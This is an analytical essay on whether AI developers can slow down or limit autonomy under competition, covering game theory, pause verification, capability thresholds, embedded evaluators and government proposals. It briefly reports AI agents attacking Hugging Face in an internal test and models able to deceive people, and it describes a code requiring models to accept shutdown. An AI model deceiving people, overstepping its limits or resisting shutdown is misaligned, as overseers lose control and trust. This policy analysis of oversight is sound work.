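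In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of the disagreement in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break the guests' arguments into premises, and compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides rarely disagreed about present facts and differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree on the current state of the technology, and both consider extinction unacceptable. But LeCun expects gradual development in which countermeasures follow each breakthrough, while Yampolskiy thinks existential risks allow no second chance. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but the same dispute divides MIRI from Narayanan and Kapoor.

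Track records give little help in choosing between them, because accuracy on the 2022 tournament's short-term questions was unrelated to beliefs about existential risk. Hubinger and Hinton know the technology well, but that does not make them experts on how governments respond to emergencies.

Experience is also of little help, because nobody has seen a superintelligence. Even ten years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence about the size of the risk. The chance of such a decade would be about 90% if the risk were 1% a year, and 99.95% if it were 0.005% a year. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 47% chance after those ten years.

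## Whether limits on autonomy and pace hold under competition

A critic can object that people will lose control of AI only if they choose to take the risk, because nothing forces a company to give its AI systems more autonomy or to build their successors quickly. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, and a company that fears where its research is heading can slow it down. The strength of this objection depends on how freely a company can choose when its rivals face the same choice.

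People inside the leading AI companies say competition makes it hard for any one company to slow down. In July 2026, 1,224 employees signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. They asked the US government to help develop the tools that would make a joint slowdown possible, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Their account is convenient, since it excuses each of them from slowing down alone, but the pressure they describe would also affect a company that sincerely wanted to be careful.

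### Why each developer carries on

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to slow down or continue at full speed. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company.

| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3 for each | 0 for A, 4 for B |
| A continues | 4 for A, 0 for B | 1 for each |

Both companies would rather slow down together than race, because they would have time to make their systems safe. But if B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down too and 4 by continuing, perhaps because it wins B's customers. If B continues, A gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by continuing. A therefore continues whatever it expects B to do, B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses to describe the companies'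 position.

The same reasoning applies to autonomy. Claude repaired Anthropic's crashing training jobs in two hours because nobody had to approve each test. A company that required those approvals would work more slowly every day than rivals that didn't.

The example may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that a company that continues alone will enjoy its lead. A company that fears losing control of its own system might value continuing alone at 2 instead of 4. It would then prefer to slow down if its rival did, and would continue only if its rival continued. Anthropic described roughly these preferences in June, when it wrote that it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. If continuing alone were worth 4 to Anthropic, it would have a reason to go back on this as soon as the others had stopped.

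### What verification would change

If both companies value a lone lead at only 2, each needs nothing more than proof that the other has slowed down. If they value it at 4, they also need a way to respond to cheating. Suppose they agree to slow down, and each will resume at full speed if it catches the other continuing in secret. Let *q* be the probability of catching a cheat before it gains a lead. Cheating is then worth, on average,

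*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 4 = 4 − 3*q*.

This is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement if *q* is above one third, so mediocre inspections would be enough. But if a secret lead could set off an intelligence explosion, that lead might be worth 10. Cheating would then yield 10 − 9*q*, and inspectors would have to catch more than 78% of cheats to make it unprofitable. Inspections therefore have to be better when the next system might be more powerful.

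Anthropic says good inspections would be difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses general-purpose inputs. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Countries have solved similar problems, for example in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but needed decades to build the infrastructure and trust. A company could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would achieve much less because it would mainly change which company leads.

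### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Companies have also tried to bind themselves in advance with capability thresholds, which require stronger safeguards once tests show that a model's dangerous abilities have reached a set level. With thresholds, nobody has to predict when a model will reach that level, and companies don't pay for safeguards that their current models don't need.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels that require safeguards, High and the higher level, Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches High before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice. A board committee oversees their decisions.

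In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had done so well in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out hacking ability at the upper level, Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described plans to secure the company's research systems and monitor more of its models' written reasoning.

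By early September OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, meaning that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without help (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*). OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but reserve its most powerful hacking abilities for a limited group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

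The threshold changed OpenAI's behavior, and the company acted on a suspicion without waiting for proof. But it also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. The dates alone don't show whether it took twenty-seven days because its engineers worked quickly or because its managers were in a hurry.

A threshold also protects people only if the company measures the ability before that ability causes harm. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face might already have reached the Critical level. OpenAI had not confirmed this by late July. A company that must run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, as OpenAI was doing, needs strong safeguards around the test before it knows the result.

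### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version of the policy, the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the work. Automation must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to growth in computing power or other inputs.

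In August, Anthropic's public report put the speed-up below two (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026), but the private version allowed for a higher figure. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

According to Cotra, Anthropic had written by early November, in the filing for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR found that the pace had about doubled and considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already met the threshold. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has met it. Cotra's summary suggests that expecting a doubled pace is enough to meet the threshold. If so, being about to meet it differs little from having met it.

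All the parties agree that AI has made the research much faster, but they disagree about whether a rough estimate of the speed-up falls just above or just below the threshold. METR's estimate is so uncertain that a company could not tell exactly when it had crossed a threshold of two. If errors are equally likely in both directions, by the time a company's best estimate reaches two, there is an even chance that the true figure has already passed it. OpenAI applied a more cautious rule to Astra, acting because it could not rule out the Critical level. Under that rule, Anthropic would have treated its threshold as crossed in August.

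Even then, nothing would have slowed down automatically, because Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain why its safeguards are still good enough. The quality of such explanations therefore matters, and METR criticized an earlier one in a May 2026 review. Anthropic had argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely, which is close to what METR found at the company that autumn.

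METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field since its release. The lack of reports is reasonable evidence about a model already in use, but this kind of evidence isn't available before a model is released.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts that AI companies will change or ignore a threshold if crossing it seems harmless, but will be careful with a model that is obviously dangerous even if it has not technically crossed one. Amodei gives a reason for this flexibility in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that a company following a rigid list of requirements may well spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter very little, and still miss some of the biggest risks. The unexpected teamwork of OpenAI's agents supports his argument. But a company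 is most likely to decide that a requirement is pointless when meeting it would delay a product, so someone without a stake in the release should have to agree before the company sets it aside.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could fill that role. They are the first step in the plan that Amodei published in September 2026, when he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Each leading company would give a team of outsiders ongoing access, like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need government support because some such agreements are legally difficult. In the third step, democratic governments would seek an agreement with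 authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and in October it gave six METR staff this kind of access, as it reports in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

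Because METR now works inside both companies, it could in principle tell each whether the other was keeping an agreement, without passing on secrets. That would solve part of the verification problem for these two companies, but it would not reveal a hidden project at a company that doesn't let evaluators in, or in another country.

The public learns much less than the evaluators do. For example, Anthropic redacted material from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, although METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full report.

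### Pauses made and promised

Companies have already slowed down on their own. Altman said that the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and the company slowed its work on Astra a few weeks later. It still released one of the year's strongest models in September. A leading company can evidently pause for a few weeks and stay competitive, which the simple two-company example would not predict. But these slowdowns followed an embarrassing public failure and a discovery about a particular model, and no company has yet paused for a year while its rivals continued.

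Microsoft has proposed a limit on its own models' autonomy. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a draft code that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the code, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules to complete it. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it was published in September, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. Competition will test the code once customers can compare Microsoft's models with others that finish more tasks.

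Amodei thinks a slowdown would be worthwhile now, although he saw little point in one in 2023. Models then could not act as coherent agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous models. Today's models can do both. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

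Critics doubt that the companies are sincere about slowing AI development. Outlook Business quotes David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, accusing Anthropic of warning that AI could end humanity and then racing ahead anyway. The AI researcher Gary Marcus argued that Anthropic wants to publicize its share sale by getting people to discuss a pause it does not plan to make.

A company that promises to pause if everyone else does gives up nothing while nobody else is pausing. Its actions to make a joint pause possible are better evidence than the promise. By that standard, giving METR access counts in Anthropic's favour, even with the redactions. OpenAI's record is more mixed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states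 including Massachusetts. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

### What governments could add

A government can impose the same limit on every company in its territory, so that none loses by complying. Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that developers will not escape the trap without uniformly enforced rules. A September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) asks the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties can verify, because AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act.

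The US government has already delayed some models. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to parts of it. The companies obeyed despite competing with each other, although the government published few rules to explain its decisions. But these measures applied to releases, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. Under the law Amodei proposed in June, outside testers would have to examine powerful models for four dangers, including loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model's deployment, but this law would also let a company keep running the blocked model internally.

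The main argument against going further is that China would not slow down. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, because "the Chinese won't pause". A lead would let American companies slow down somewhat without falling behind. Suppose they are six months ahead and halve their pace. After a year, they will have made six months' worth of progress and their Chinese rivals a year's worth, so the lead will be gone. The slowdown will have delayed the American companies' progress by six months. At any other reduced pace, the delay would also be six months by the time they lost the lead. To gain the year or two that Amodei wants, they would need a longer lead or Chinese participation. The possible delay would be longer if the rivals progress partly by copying American models, since they would then slow down too.

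Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further than Amodei. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use. This problem is hard to avoid because a ban on superintelligence alone might take effect only after someone had built it, while a list of traits broad enough to give early warning will probably include some useful and fairly safe systems.

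In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. The ban would address the pace of progress more directly and leave most uses of AI alone. But Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so lawmakers would have to decide how much of the work an AI system may do before the system counts as building its successor. Inspectors would then have to measure that share inside each company, which METR found difficult even with extensive access.

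In a statement on 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law, so for now the plan places no new duty on any company. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a more promising place than Congress to answer Bessent. The answer would depend on the independent checks, because neither country is likely to slow down on principles alone if it cannot inspect the other's data centres.
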